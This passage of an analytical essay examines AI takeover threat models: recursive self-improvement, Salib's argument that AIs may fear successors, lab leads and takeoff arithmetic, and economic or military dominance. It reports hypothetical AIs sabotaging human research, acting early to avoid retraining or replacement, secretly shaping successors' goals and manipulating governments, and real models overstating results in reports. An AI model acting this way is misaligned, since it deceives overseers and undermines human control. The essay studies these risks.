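Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Jared Kaplan, who published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), notes there that loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning. Loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, according to Mowshowitz, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress over those three years must have come from later stages of training. In 2026, by contrast, loss seems to have broken from its trend while two broader capability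 indexes did not, as Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output.

Human research might explain the fall in loss. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI struggled for two years to make its pretraining runs larger, then fixed the problem. The fix would have let OpenAI apply two years of accumulated research at once and use computing power that it had been unable to use before. gw isn't certain that this is correct, but thinks it should be the default explanation until there is a better one. If it is correct, people produced the largest recent break in an AI trend by solving one problem that had held back many other improvements. Another backlog like this could give a new model an unusually large advantage over the last one without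 self-improvement.

### When earlier AIs help to build the new one

By the time a laboratory can train a superhuman system, earlier AIs may be doing much of the laboratory's research. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Discussing this figure in a July entry in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone were more than doubling what individual researchers could do.

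METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines the effect on progress as a whole. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), it found that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

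Outsiders can't fully check these findings, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The blogger nostalgebraist suggests instead, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that Anthropic may have been getting the same benefit from training its models to reason that OpenAI got earlier. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have helped much, and Anthropic had no such acceleration until late 2025. If that explanation is right, much of Anthropic's gain came from a method that people had developed.

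Whether a sudden takeover involved recursive self-improvement would depend partly on who did the work of building the AI. If a laboratory had trained a superhuman system in 2020, people would have done nearly all the work, so a takeover by that system would have been a clear example of one without recursive self-improvement. If a laboratory trains such a system in 2027, earlier AIs may have done most of the work. The system would then be a product of recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, even if it never changed its own design and no intelligence explosion took place.

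If AI systems that do research only double its speed, a system that takes 12 months to develop would have taken 24 without them. People could still have built it, and it would have been just as dangerous when they first ran it. But suppose AI research speeds up until six months produce as much progress as people would make in twenty years. Without AI researchers, the system would have taken about two decades to develop, and self-improvement would be the main reason that people had so little time to prepare.

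Anthropic's estimated doubling is much closer to the first case, although that may change. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) treats METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until AI is superintelligent. A shortage of computing power for experiments could hold progress back.

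## Might an AI seize power before improving itself?

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that an AI that wanted to take over might have stronger reasons against making itself more intelligent first than for it. He starts from the standard argument that a highly capable AI could threaten humanity if its goals differed from ours. In the same way, a more capable successor could threaten the AI that made it. When Salib writes that an AI would "fear" or "want" something, he means only that a system good at pursuing goals would act as if it did.

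If he is right, an intelligence explosion is less likely than most accounts assume. But an AI that declined to improve itself could still try to take over, and it might have reason to hurry.

### How a successor could threaten its maker

In one of Salib's examples, an AI that makes paper clips builds a more powerful AI to collect steel. The new AI soon starts taking apart the computers the paper clip AI runs on.

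Giving its successor a copy of its own goal might not help the paper clip AI. If training rewarded the AI only for the paper clips it made itself, a successor with the same kind of goal would care only about the successor's own paper clips. The two would compete for metal, and the successor would probably win.

Even if both systems learned from the same reward, they might end up with different goals. Salib cites an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open chests in a virtual world that always had more chests than keys. They then moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests. The AI gathered every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It had apparently learned to value the keys themselves.

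Similarly, an AI that learned to make paper clips by bending wire might come to value bending wire. Its successor might discover that casting is faster and come to value casting. The successor would make more paper clips but use up metal that the first AI wanted to bend. To pass on the goal it had actually learned, the first AI would have to find that goal among billions of parameters, which is also one of the main obstacles for human researchers. Salib concludes that AIs would find it about as hard as people do to control a more capable system.

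### Which ability comes first

Whether an AI would refrain from self-improvement depends on when it becomes able to do three things: improve itself, recognize the danger of doing so, and align the improved system (make sure it shares the original AI's goals). Salib considers every order in which an AI could gain these abilities.

An AI might recognize the danger first, then become good enough at AI research to improve itself, and learn to align its successors only later. In that case, it would refuse to improve itself until it had solved alignment. Salib thinks this order is the most likely, so he predicts that progress will plateau for a time at about human level, at least if the AIs have any say. People and AIs would then be working on alignment with roughly equal ability, and people might solve it first.

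If the AI could improve itself before it recognized any danger in doing so, it would start at once. If it later recognized the danger but still couldn't align a successor, it would stop at the level it had reached. But if it learned alignment before it noticed the danger, it would never have a reason to stop, and its intelligence would rise as far as it could go, as in the classic accounts of an intelligence explosion.

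An AI might also learn to solve alignment before it could improve itself, and then improve itself safely as soon as it could. Salib argues that this is likely only if alignment is easier than AI research. In that case people would probably solve alignment soon, since they can already do AI research.

He thinks the danger is easiest to recognize because an AI needs to know only that it has goals and that a stronger system could have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it also needs to know a great deal about machine learning. He thinks alignment is hardest to achieve because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI with the wrong goals than with the right ones, so an AI would probably discover some of the wrong ways first.

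This ranking applies to AIs that pursue their own goals and set out to improve themselves. Language models don't fit that description, but they have been speeding up AI research. Salib reports that GPT-4 could readily explain why one AI might fear another. Later models presumably can too, yet they write most of Anthropic's code. This doesn't refute his prediction about human-level systems with goals of their own, but it shows that an AI can explain the danger and still help build its successor.

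### Gans's economic model

The economist Joshua Gans had reached a similar conclusion with a formal model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). In the model's economy, any agent can take everything that weaker agents own. An AI that wants to make paper clips starts with no power. If it could build up power by itself, and each increase brought in more resources than it used, the AI would continue until it owned everything.

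Gans then assumes that an AI can improve only by switching on other AIs with specialized goals. To gain power, the paper clip AI would have to switch on an AI whose goal was to accumulate power. That new AI would soon be stronger than the paper clip AI and would take its resources, leaving it unable to make any paper clips. The paper clip AI therefore leaves the power-seeking AI switched off. It will switch on AIs that only do research, because they can't take anything from it.

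Salib says the model relies on two strong assumptions: that an AI can improve itself only by creating narrower AIs that specialize in accumulating power, and that it cannot solve the alignment problem. Gans acknowledges that the danger would return if an AI could improve as a single integrated system while keeping its original goals.

The model is reassuring because in the model, an AI that won't build a powerful successor stays powerless and has to trade for what it wants. But an AI might already be good enough at hacking or deception to gain power without building a successor, in which case its fear of successors wouldn't restrain it.

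### A reason to act early

People would keep building more capable AIs even if existing ones refused to help. An AI with reason to fear successors it built itself would have the same reason to fear those built by people. It would also have reason to fear being replaced, since developers usually stop running old models when they have better ones. Salib suggests that AIs might respond by sabotaging human research. They could corrupt data, add bugs to code, damage hardware or produce false results.

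Salib notes that such sabotage might prevent people from destroying themselves by building a superintelligence. But an AI that wanted permanent safety from successors would have to stop every laboratory in the world and keep people from switching it off in response. A commenter on *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* calls this "roughly equivalent to taking over the world".

*Can the AI afford to wait?* considers when such an AI would act. Waiting might improve its chances, but in the meantime its developers might retrain it in a way that changes its goals, or replace it with another model. In an example with invented numbers, the AI has a 10% chance of taking over now and would have a 40% chance in a year if it were still running with the same goals. If the probability of that is 50%, waiting gives it a 20% chance overall, so it should wait. If the probability is only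 20%, waiting gives it an 8% chance, so it should act now.

This comparison assumes that the AI gets nothing it wants unless it takes over. A commenter on the essay points out that the AI could also trade with people, seek legal rights or try to persuade others to share its values. An AI with a 10% chance of winning might well prefer one of these. The deadline may also be less strict. *Future agents shouldn't care about being undeployed for misbehavior* observes that withdrawal need not be permanent if developers keep a copy of the model. But a stored copy would do little to reassure an AI that expected a successor with different goals to take over before anyone ran it again.

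Salib believes his argument should lower estimates of the total risk from AI, but that depends on how often fear of successors would lead an AI to seize power early. In the earlier invented example, the overall chance of a fast takeover was 11%. If AIs' reluctance to improve themselves cut the chance of an explosion from 50% to 25% and changed nothing else, the total would fall to 6.5%. But if their fear of successors also raised the chance of a fast takeover if there was no explosion from 2% to 8%, the total would be 11% again, and more than half of fast takeovers would happen without an explosion.

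### Is takeover easier than self-improvement?

Fear of successors could give an AI a motive to seize power early, but it would still need the ability to do so. KvmanThinking (2025) suggested in a LessWrong question, *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving*, that any AI able to improve itself safely would already be able to take over. To become more intelligent without changing its goals, an AI would need to understand its own mind very well. An AI intelligent enough to do that might also be intelligent enough to take over without any improvement.

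SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a fictional AI, Sable, that takes power before improving itself. After escaping from its developer, Sable tries to improve itself but finds that more training would alter its goals. It isn't intelligent enough to redesign itself by hand, so it waits. Rival AIs then become its main worry. It sabotages the companies developing them, but it can't reach some military laboratories, so it looks for ways to weaken human control more generally. Sable doesn't understand its own mind well enough to improve itself safely until three years after its creation, when it already has power.

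The story shows how fear of successors could lead to a takeover before an intelligence explosion, but Yudkowsky and Soares chose how hard self-improvement and seizing power would be for Sable. In reality, an AI that already ran a country's power grid and military drones might find it easier to seize power than to redesign itself, while a closely monitored research AI might find self-improvement easier because AI research would be its job.

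One commenter on *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* thinks the first AI as good at research as a top human would find ways to improve itself without changing its goals too much. For example, it could choose its own training material or build on the methods that produced it, which would already tend to produce similar systems. The commenter adds that an AI with a chance to take over the world might accept a fair amount of change to its goals. If this is right, Salib overestimates how long an AI would need to wait, and self-improvement could still come first.

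### Would an AI hold back in practice?

A developer can also make the choice for the AI. In the LessWrong discussion, Josh Snider agreed that AIs could probably take over before they could create more powerful AIs that fully shared their values. He thought this would not prevent disaster, because companies would have their AIs work on improvement anyway. *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* concedes that companies could punish refusals or keep trying until a model complied. An AI might then do the work while secretly trying to give its successor the goals it wanted.

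Competition could have the same effect without any pressure from developers. A commenter on that essay describes a role-playing exercise in which all the AIs were misaligned and refused to start an intelligence explosion because they doubted they could control the resulting superintelligences. Another commenter replied that a real AI might reason, as people do now, that if it refused, another company's AI would go ahead. In the LessWrong discussion, the user faul_sname pointed out that even if 99 out of 100 AIs held back, the hundredth could build the successor.

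Salib thinks AIs might cooperate better than people, because the first ones able to improve themselves would be few and might be able to inspect one another's code. But this cooperation would make a joint takeover easier.

Some ways of becoming more powerful carry less risk for the AI. It could copy itself, as long as the copies' interests didn't conflict. Faster hardware would leave its design unchanged, but Salib thinks the AI might have to build a chip factory, which people could notice. It could avoid this by taking over existing chips. Salib also warns that a mind running much faster might develop new priorities.

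AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes other limited measures that Sable takes. It replaces its developer's smaller model with a version that is exactly what it wants. It also creates specialists that are more intelligent in one narrow field but altered to follow orders. An AI could therefore become considerably more powerful even if it refused to create a superintelligent successor.

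An AI also might not care whether its goals last. KvmanThinking argued that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to keep that goal, since a future version with a different one would do less to achieve it. Zac Hatfield-Dodds asked why anyone should be so confident that AIs able to improve themselves would have stable goals of this kind. faul_sname noted that a present-day AI agent asked to speed up code for AI chips will usually rewrite and test it, and is very unlikely to ask whether the code will help train a competitor. An AI like this would have no reason to refuse to build its successor, but also no reason to seize power before someone else did.

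AIs that acted early would be more likely to fail. *Can the AI afford to wait?* suggests that the first AI to attempt a takeover might be worse than people at many intellectual tasks, and that defenses that would fail against a superintelligence might stop it. A commenter on the other essay suggests that the first AIs to try would probably be those that most overestimated their chances. But an AI that judged its chances accurately would wait longer if its developers were good at detecting and stopping takeover attempts. As another commenter replied, the better developers are at this, the more capable an AI is likely to be when it finally gets past them.

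## Does self-improvement turn a small lead into a decisive one?

If an AI improved itself, its rivals might do the same. If several AIs became superintelligent within weeks of one another, none could count on defeating the rest. Rapid self-improvement could therefore let a single AI take over only if that AI ended up far enough ahead of its rivals.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that whether a small lead becomes decisive depends on how the lead compares with the length of the takeoff. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leading project will almost certainly finish before the next one starts, as in Yudkowsky's three-week example. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it together, possibly without any of them getting far ahead. A takeoff of intermediate length could produce either outcome.

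To find out how long leads tend to be, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop. The slower country was about one month behind in putting a person into space, four months behind in launching a satellite and in building a long-range missile, and three to five years behind in the other three cases, which included the atomic and hydrogen bombs. These leads are mostly longer than a takeoff of a few weeks and much shorter than one of several decades.

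A lead can be decisive even when it is shorter than the takeoff, if the takeoff speeds up. In one of Bostrom's examples, a project needs nine months to go from human level to the point where its AI does most of the work of improving itself, and then three more months to reach superintelligence. A rival is six months behind. After a year, the leader has a superintelligence, while the rival's AI is still three months from doing most of the work of improving itself.

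### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose research at the leading company becomes *s* times as fast when its AI crosses some threshold, and the nearest rival crosses the same threshold *L* months later. In those *L* months, the leader makes as much progress as it would ordinarily make in *s* × *L* months. With a tenfold speed-up and a three-month lead, the gap grows to 30 months of ordinary progress, about the time between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

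Once the rival also crosses the threshold, both companies move at the same speed and the gap stops growing. The leader is still three months ahead, but each company now makes two and a half years of ordinary progress in that time, so the leader's system stays much more advanced than the rival's.

Copying can shrink the gap. If rivals can copy each advance *d* months after the leader makes it, and *d* is less than *L*, they are never more than *d* months behind, so the gap is at most *s* × *d*. If copying takes one month in the example above, the gap is 10 months of ordinary progress instead of 30. Copying that takes longer than three months makes no difference, because the rival will make the same advance sooner by itself.

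The speed-up matters as much as the lead. At the twofold speed-up METR estimated for Anthropic, a three-month lead would grow to only six months of ordinary progress.

Real research would probably speed up gradually, so the rival would also be accelerating before it reached the threshold, and the gap would be smaller than in this model. The model also ignores differences in computing power, and the possibility that a leader with better products could earn more money and buy more chips than its rivals. It treats every advance as equally easy to copy, but a company several generations behind might not understand what it was trying to copy. Bostrom compares a follower to a cyclist who is sheltered from the wind by the riders in front, but loses that shelter after falling too far back.

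The fast period might also end. Suppose the AI systems run out of easy improvements after 20 months' worth of progress, and research returns to its ordinary speed. The leader gets through the fast period in two months. The rival starts its own fast period a month after the leader finishes, and completes it in two months. The gap grows to 21 months of ordinary progress but is back to three months by the end of the fifth month. A leader in this position would have only a short time to use its large advantage.

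### What decides whether progress accelerates

The simple model takes the speed-up as given. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider where it might come from. They imagine that AI systems have taken over all research on AI software, while the number of chips stays fixed. Better software lets the same chips do more research, which speeds up progress. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, which slows progress down.

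The parameter *r* measures which effect is stronger. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before if *r* is above 1, and more time if *r* is below 1.

Suppose that *r* is 4/3 and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, but the next one requires about 1.7 times as much research, so it takes 84% as long. Ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement, take just over five months. If *r* is 0.8 instead, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, and ten take about two years.

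The effect on a lead is even larger. Suppose a rival starts three months later and copies nothing. When the leader completes its tenth doubling, its software is about 190 times as efficient as the rival's if *r* is 4/3, but only about 1.5 times as efficient if *r* is 0.8. Progress is fast by ordinary standards in both cases.

Eth and Davidson estimate that *r* is probably above 1, because AI software seems to have improved faster than research effort has grown. In image recognition, for example, the computing power needed to run a program of a given quality fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. If research effort in that field took longer than 15 months to double, *r* was above 1 there. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that software progress is hard to measure, especially when a new system does things that earlier ones could not.

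A more serious objection is that AI research needs computing power as well as researchers, because researchers test their ideas by training models. In the past, the supply of chips grew along with the number of researchers, so some of the progress that looks like a return to research effort may have come from running more and larger experiments. A million AIs doing research on a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. Eth and Davidson agree that this would slow progress, as would the months it can take to train each new model. But they think an intelligence explosion could happen anyway, because better algorithms have also reduced the computing power that experiments and training runs need.

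### How long each round takes

With *r* at 4/3, the shrinking doubling times in the example never add up to more than a little over six months, however many doublings there are. Taken literally, the model predicts infinite efficiency within that time. Economists' models of self-improvement often have this feature, which mathematicians call a singularity.

Toby Ord shows in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that such growth is harder to achieve than these models imply. The models treat improvement as continuous, but a feedback loop works in rounds. A person or an AI has to design, build and deploy each improvement before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

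Infinitely many rounds of self-improvement can fit into a finite time only if the rounds keep getting shorter, and do so quickly enough. They fit if each round takes half as long as the last, as in Chalmers's example of machines that keep doubling in speed. But if the rounds take 1 month, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit, so a singularity never arrives, however productive each round is. If no round can take less than, say, a week, growth could be faster than exponential for a while, but it could not become infinite.

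Ord thinks generation times probably have a minimum. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but training a new model from scratch takes months, and developing a successor to today's best chip-making machines could take decades. The quickest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so they would probably run out of improvements soon. He suggests progress might accelerate as AI systems replace people in the loop, then settle at a fast exponential rate, and finally level off.

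A lead can become decisive without infinite growth. Ord warns that making research just ten times as fast would bring many of the same dangers, and that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. His result suggests comparing the lead with the generation time, which is how long one round of self-improvement takes. If a round takes at least a month, a leader that is three months ahead can complete at most three rounds before its rival starts the first. If each round doubles the AI's capability, the leader will be up to eight times as capable as when it started. If a round takes six months, the leader won't have finished one by then.

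It may be hard to predict how far the process will go. Ord points out that accelerating progress cannot prove that an explosion is under way, since the returns might fall later, and that slow progress cannot rule one out. An estimate of *r* from past data is therefore weaker evidence about the future than the sharp threshold at 1 might suggest.

### Tests of AI systems as researchers

If computing power for experiments is scarce, researchers can make more progress by choosing experiments well, a skill they call research taste. *TastyBench*, a project to measure this skill in language models, describes it as a multiplier on computing power because a researcher with good taste learns more from each experiment.

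In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tested this skill by giving AI models eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, but the same coding agent always carried out the work, so differences in programming skill did not affect the comparison. They also recruited 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

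A laboratory that became 2.3 times as efficient could learn as much from 100 chips as it had previously learned from 230. That would ease the shortage of computing power but not remove it. If efficiency kept doubling every three months, it would rise 16-fold over a further year, and a rival three months behind would get half as much from each chip. The evidence for this trend comes from eight tasks, which are too few to show that it extends to all AI research.

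Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, also from October 2026, tested whether models could invent something new. Researchers had recently developed a better training method that two of the models had not seen. Epoch AI asked these models to come up with an equally good method and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that made their results sound better than they were. Two newer models did better but didn't match the human method, even though they knew about it.

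These results may differ partly because Opus 5.5 is newer than the models that had not seen Epoch AI's method, but the tasks also differ. Jaffe and Sherburn measured how well a model could investigate a problem it was given, while Epoch AI asked for an original idea good enough to compete with the best recent human work.

Judging other people's ideas also still seems difficult for models. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared their answers with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Researchers would agree with one another on an estimated 77%.

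The tests suggest that AI systems can already speed up large parts of AI research, but that people still contribute many of the important ideas, which would limit the speed-up. For example, if inventing new methods takes up a fifth of research time and AI cannot shorten it, research as a whole can become at most five times as fast. A three-month lead could then grow into a gap of at most 15 months of ordinary progress. The limit would disappear if models learned to invent methods as well as they now choose experiments.

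### How small leads were in late 2026

The two strongest companies were very close in November 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked the two models first and second. On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI published AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a famous conjecture about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s.

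Release dates are an imperfect guide to who is ahead. A company can finish a proof or a model early and withhold it until a competitor is about to publish. Leading laboratories also have stronger unreleased models, and outsiders know little about how those compare. A lead can stay secret for years when the advance is an idea. Bostrom notes that British government cryptographers knew the main ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, several years before academics published them.

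The best models that anyone can download come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the leading American models. One reason the gap isn't larger is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

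Distillation makes *d*, the time it takes to copy an advance, fairly short for any model a company sells. Distillation is much less useful for copying a model the company keeps to itself. A laboratory that used its best AI only for its own research would therefore be harder to copy just when its progress was accelerating. Ideas would still leak through spies, conversations and employees who changed jobs.

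Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic are one month apart and a Chinese company is six months behind the leader. If the leader's research then becomes ten times as fast, and nobody can copy the speedup, its lead grows to 10 months of ordinary progress over the nearest rival and 60 months over the Chinese company. The leader could be far ahead of most of the world but much less far ahead of its closest competitor, and an AI attempting a takeover would have to deal with that competitor as well as everyone else.

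### Kokotajlo's case for a slow takeoff

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that one project might gain a decisive strategic advantage even without a sudden explosion. He started from AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's expectation that AI progress would resemble the Industrial Revolution but happen 10 to 100 times as fast.

According to Kokotajlo, a country thirty years ahead of the rest during the industrial era could have conquered the world. His example was the Germany of 1939 sent back to 1910. If progress became 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months to three years should give the same advantage, and technology companies often have leads of that length. Kokotajlo thought the leader could keep its discoveries secret because spying and leaks would not speed up as much as research. He estimated at least a 30% chance that a single project would gain a decisive advantage if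 progress sped up this much.

Some readers doubted the comparison with Germany. One argued that the German army of 1939 would have run out of fuel and steel in 1910, because the world could not yet have supplied what it needed. Another pointed out that a thirty-year lead might be enough for a large country but not for a small organization. An AI project that spent a billion dollars a year would account for about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy, so it would have to double about 17 times to match everyone else.

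Christiano replied that a project that refused to sell its discoveries would earn less than its competitors, and so could afford less computing power. Kokotajlo answered that investors or governments might support such a project for several years without any profit. Christiano accepted that a major country could pull ahead and win a war, and that this would take less time if technology advanced faster.

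In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo (2021) reports a more basic mistake in his earlier argument. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 300 secret ideas and its rivals discover 100 a year, so the leader is three years ahead. If everyone then discovers ideas ten times as fast, the rivals need less than four months to discover those 300. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas.

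He compares two projects that keep everything secret to two identical cars that enter a highway one after the other. If one enters three seconds earlier, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the lead stays at three seconds. If 90% of their acceleration instead comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance still grows slightly, but the lead in seconds shrinks. The wind represents discoveries that everyone can use.

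The rule that a lead grows to *s* × *L* therefore applies only when the speed-up begins inside the leading project. If it comes from published research or from AI tools that anyone can buy, every project speeds up together. A three-month lead is then still only three months of progress at the old speed, and a rival working at ten times that speed can catch up on it in about nine days.

Kokotajlo concluded that progress shared by many projects tends to prevent any one of them from gaining a decisive advantage. But he thought a company would probably gain such an advantage if it did 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. A reader suggested that he should have measured the advantage in ideas all along, and Kokotajlo replied that this might be right.

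Whether a lead is better measured in ideas or in time depends on what the leader has to do. The lead in ideas matters most if the leader can win by using superior software at once, but the lead in time also matters if it has to build weapons or factories. A design that is 30 months of progress ahead of a rival's is not much use if it takes a year to build and the rival will have the same design in three months.

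### Turning a lead into economic dominance

Even a large lead in AI does not by itself give anyone power over other people. The lead also belongs at first to the company or government that runs the AI. To take over, the AI would have to escape their control or influence them enough to use their position for its own ends.

The American government already talks about AI in terms of economic dominance. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (January 2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrializing countries began to grow much faster than the rest. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether AI could produce an even wider divergence without war.

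When two economies grow at the same constant percentage each year, their relative sizes do not change. The essay argues that AI and robots could make growth speed up, because output could buy more robots and computers, which would produce still more output. A larger economy would then grow faster than a smaller one. In the essay's simplest model, each economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. If one group of countries starts with 60% of world output and the rest have 40%, the larger group's share rises to about 86% when its output has grown tenfold, and 98% when it has grown a hundredfold.

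A country or group can outgrow the rest of the world this way only if it starts with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Forethought thinks a lead in AI might raise the US share above half. Britain's share of the world economy grew about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable rise could take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

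The strongest objection is that technology spreads. Followers can often grow quickly by adopting what others have invented, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. OpenAI made its first reasoning model, o1, much easier for others to reproduce just by announcing it and publishing a graph of how its performance improved with more computing power. Rivals can take apart any robot they can buy. American AI companies would also have strong reasons to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. For example, if American AI systems instructed workers in German factories that build advanced robots, the robots and much of the knowledge would end up in Germany.

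*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* concludes that a country could probably do so only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading, which would be costly and unpopular. A commenter on the LessWrong version disagreed, arguing that leaks and spying happen at human speed. The commenter thought that if an AI-driven economy advanced much faster than that, even a small country could outgrow everyone else with a head start of years, or perhaps only months. This assumes that other countries did not attack it or cut off its trade.

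A single company would find it harder to turn a small lead into a decisive one. In a contribution to Grace's summary of Bostrom's argument, Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to compete with the rest of the world. AI companies are now much larger, and one with a $50 billion budget would need only a 200-fold gain to reach the same total. Christiano also thought an economically dominant company would be more likely to have its assets seized by force than to be able to start stealing the world's resources without serious repercussions.

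A Forethought essay describes how a company might outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose the company has the only advanced AI and owns $1 trillion worth of factories, robots and other equipment, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion worth. If the company's equipment can reproduce itself every month, the company will have $512 trillion worth after nine months. If doubling takes a year, which is closer to what Forethought expects soon after AI reaches human level, overtaking the rest of the world will take almost nine years. Forethought considers monthly doubling more plausible after an intelligence explosion in software, because much better AI might design much better robots. Without that, economic growth is too slow for a takeover within months.

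### Turning a lead into military power

Military dominance might not take as much growth. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" held by some writers on AI. According to this doctrine, the first country to automate AI research will gain a lead that nobody can close. Its AI systems will then develop new weapons, such as drone swarms, better missile defenses, or cyberattacks that stop an enemy from striking back, which the country can use to disarm its rivals with little harm to itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in the paper, wrote that after a rapid intelligence explosion "it's plausible a lead of mere months could be decisive".

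Amadori and colleagues report the doctrine's claim that any gap must keep growing once AI does the research. That claim is too strong, because if two projects improve at the same exponential rate, the ratio between their capabilities stays constant. The ratio grows only if the rate of improvement is itself still rising, and it could shrink if the trailing project copies the leader or if performance reaches a ceiling.

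A technological lead does not necessarily bring control of the world. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union and did not conquer it. Wu (2022), in the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, uses this example to argue that rivals need only enough technology to resist, which usually takes less time to develop than the means to dominate. One reader of Grace's summary thought the United States could have won if it had used its early bombs without restraint. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have made it give up.

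The example is only partly reassuring, because American leaders didn't try. They had to consider public opinion, moral objections and a serious risk of failure. Bostrom thinks an AI with a decisive advantage would be more likely than a human organization to use it, since these considerations might not restrain the AI. But today's nuclear powers have many more weapons than anyone had in 1945, and some are on submarines that are hard to find. An AI that wanted to defeat them by force would have to prevent nearly all of those weapons from being used, or be able to survive a nuclear attack.

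The time it takes to build things also limits the advantage a lead gives. A superintelligence might design an excellent missile defense in a week, but people or machines would still need months to manufacture and install it. In that time, rivals could copy the design, develop a way around it or attack. Software can be put to use much sooner. An AI that was 30 months ahead in finding security flaws might break into many systems before anyone could fix the flaws, and could take control of existing weapons.

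An AI might also gain power by working through people. Kokotajlo imagines AI systems first taking over a company, which then takes over the US government from within through lobbying, activism and some trickery, rather than by fighting a war against it. Control of the government would bring control of its army and nuclear weapons. The AI would need to be better than its human opponents at politics and deception, but it would not have to out-produce the world or build its own arsenal.

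## If several AIs advance together, could takeover still happen?

Anthropic and OpenAI were nearly level in late 2026. If the leading developers stay this close, an AI that tried to seize power would face rival AIs about as capable as itself, along with the people those rivals worked for. Karnofsky says this is one of the objections he hears most often when he argues that AI could defeat humanity.

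### The balance-of-power argument

Wu argues that people would be safer among several competing AIs than under a single one. If one AI held all the power, human survival would depend on what it wanted. If several shared power, an AI that tried to wipe people out would have to overcome the others, which might stop it if they expected human extinction to help it more than them. Wu accepts that competing AIs could still enslave people, but thinks extinction would be less likely and that people might regain some power.

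This protection comes from rivalry between the AIs, so it doesn't require anyone to build an AI that cares about people. Developers could also encourage rivalry, for instance by having AIs check one another's work and rewarding those that report misconduct.

A balance of power among AIs can protect people from any one of them, but not from a large enough coalition. Suppose there are ten equally powerful AIs, and humans without AI help are as powerful as two of them. An AI that attacks alone has a twelfth of the total power and will probably lose. But if seven of the ten attack together, they are more powerful than the other three AIs and humanity combined.

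A balance of power among AIs protects people less well where attacking is easier than defending. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that many viruses still have no cure, and that developing a defense against an engineered disease would take longer than making and releasing the disease. A single AI might therefore kill a great many people even if nine others opposed it. But it would have to defeat those nine to rule, so a balance of power is better protection against domination by one AI than against catastrophe.

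### All the AIs against all the humans

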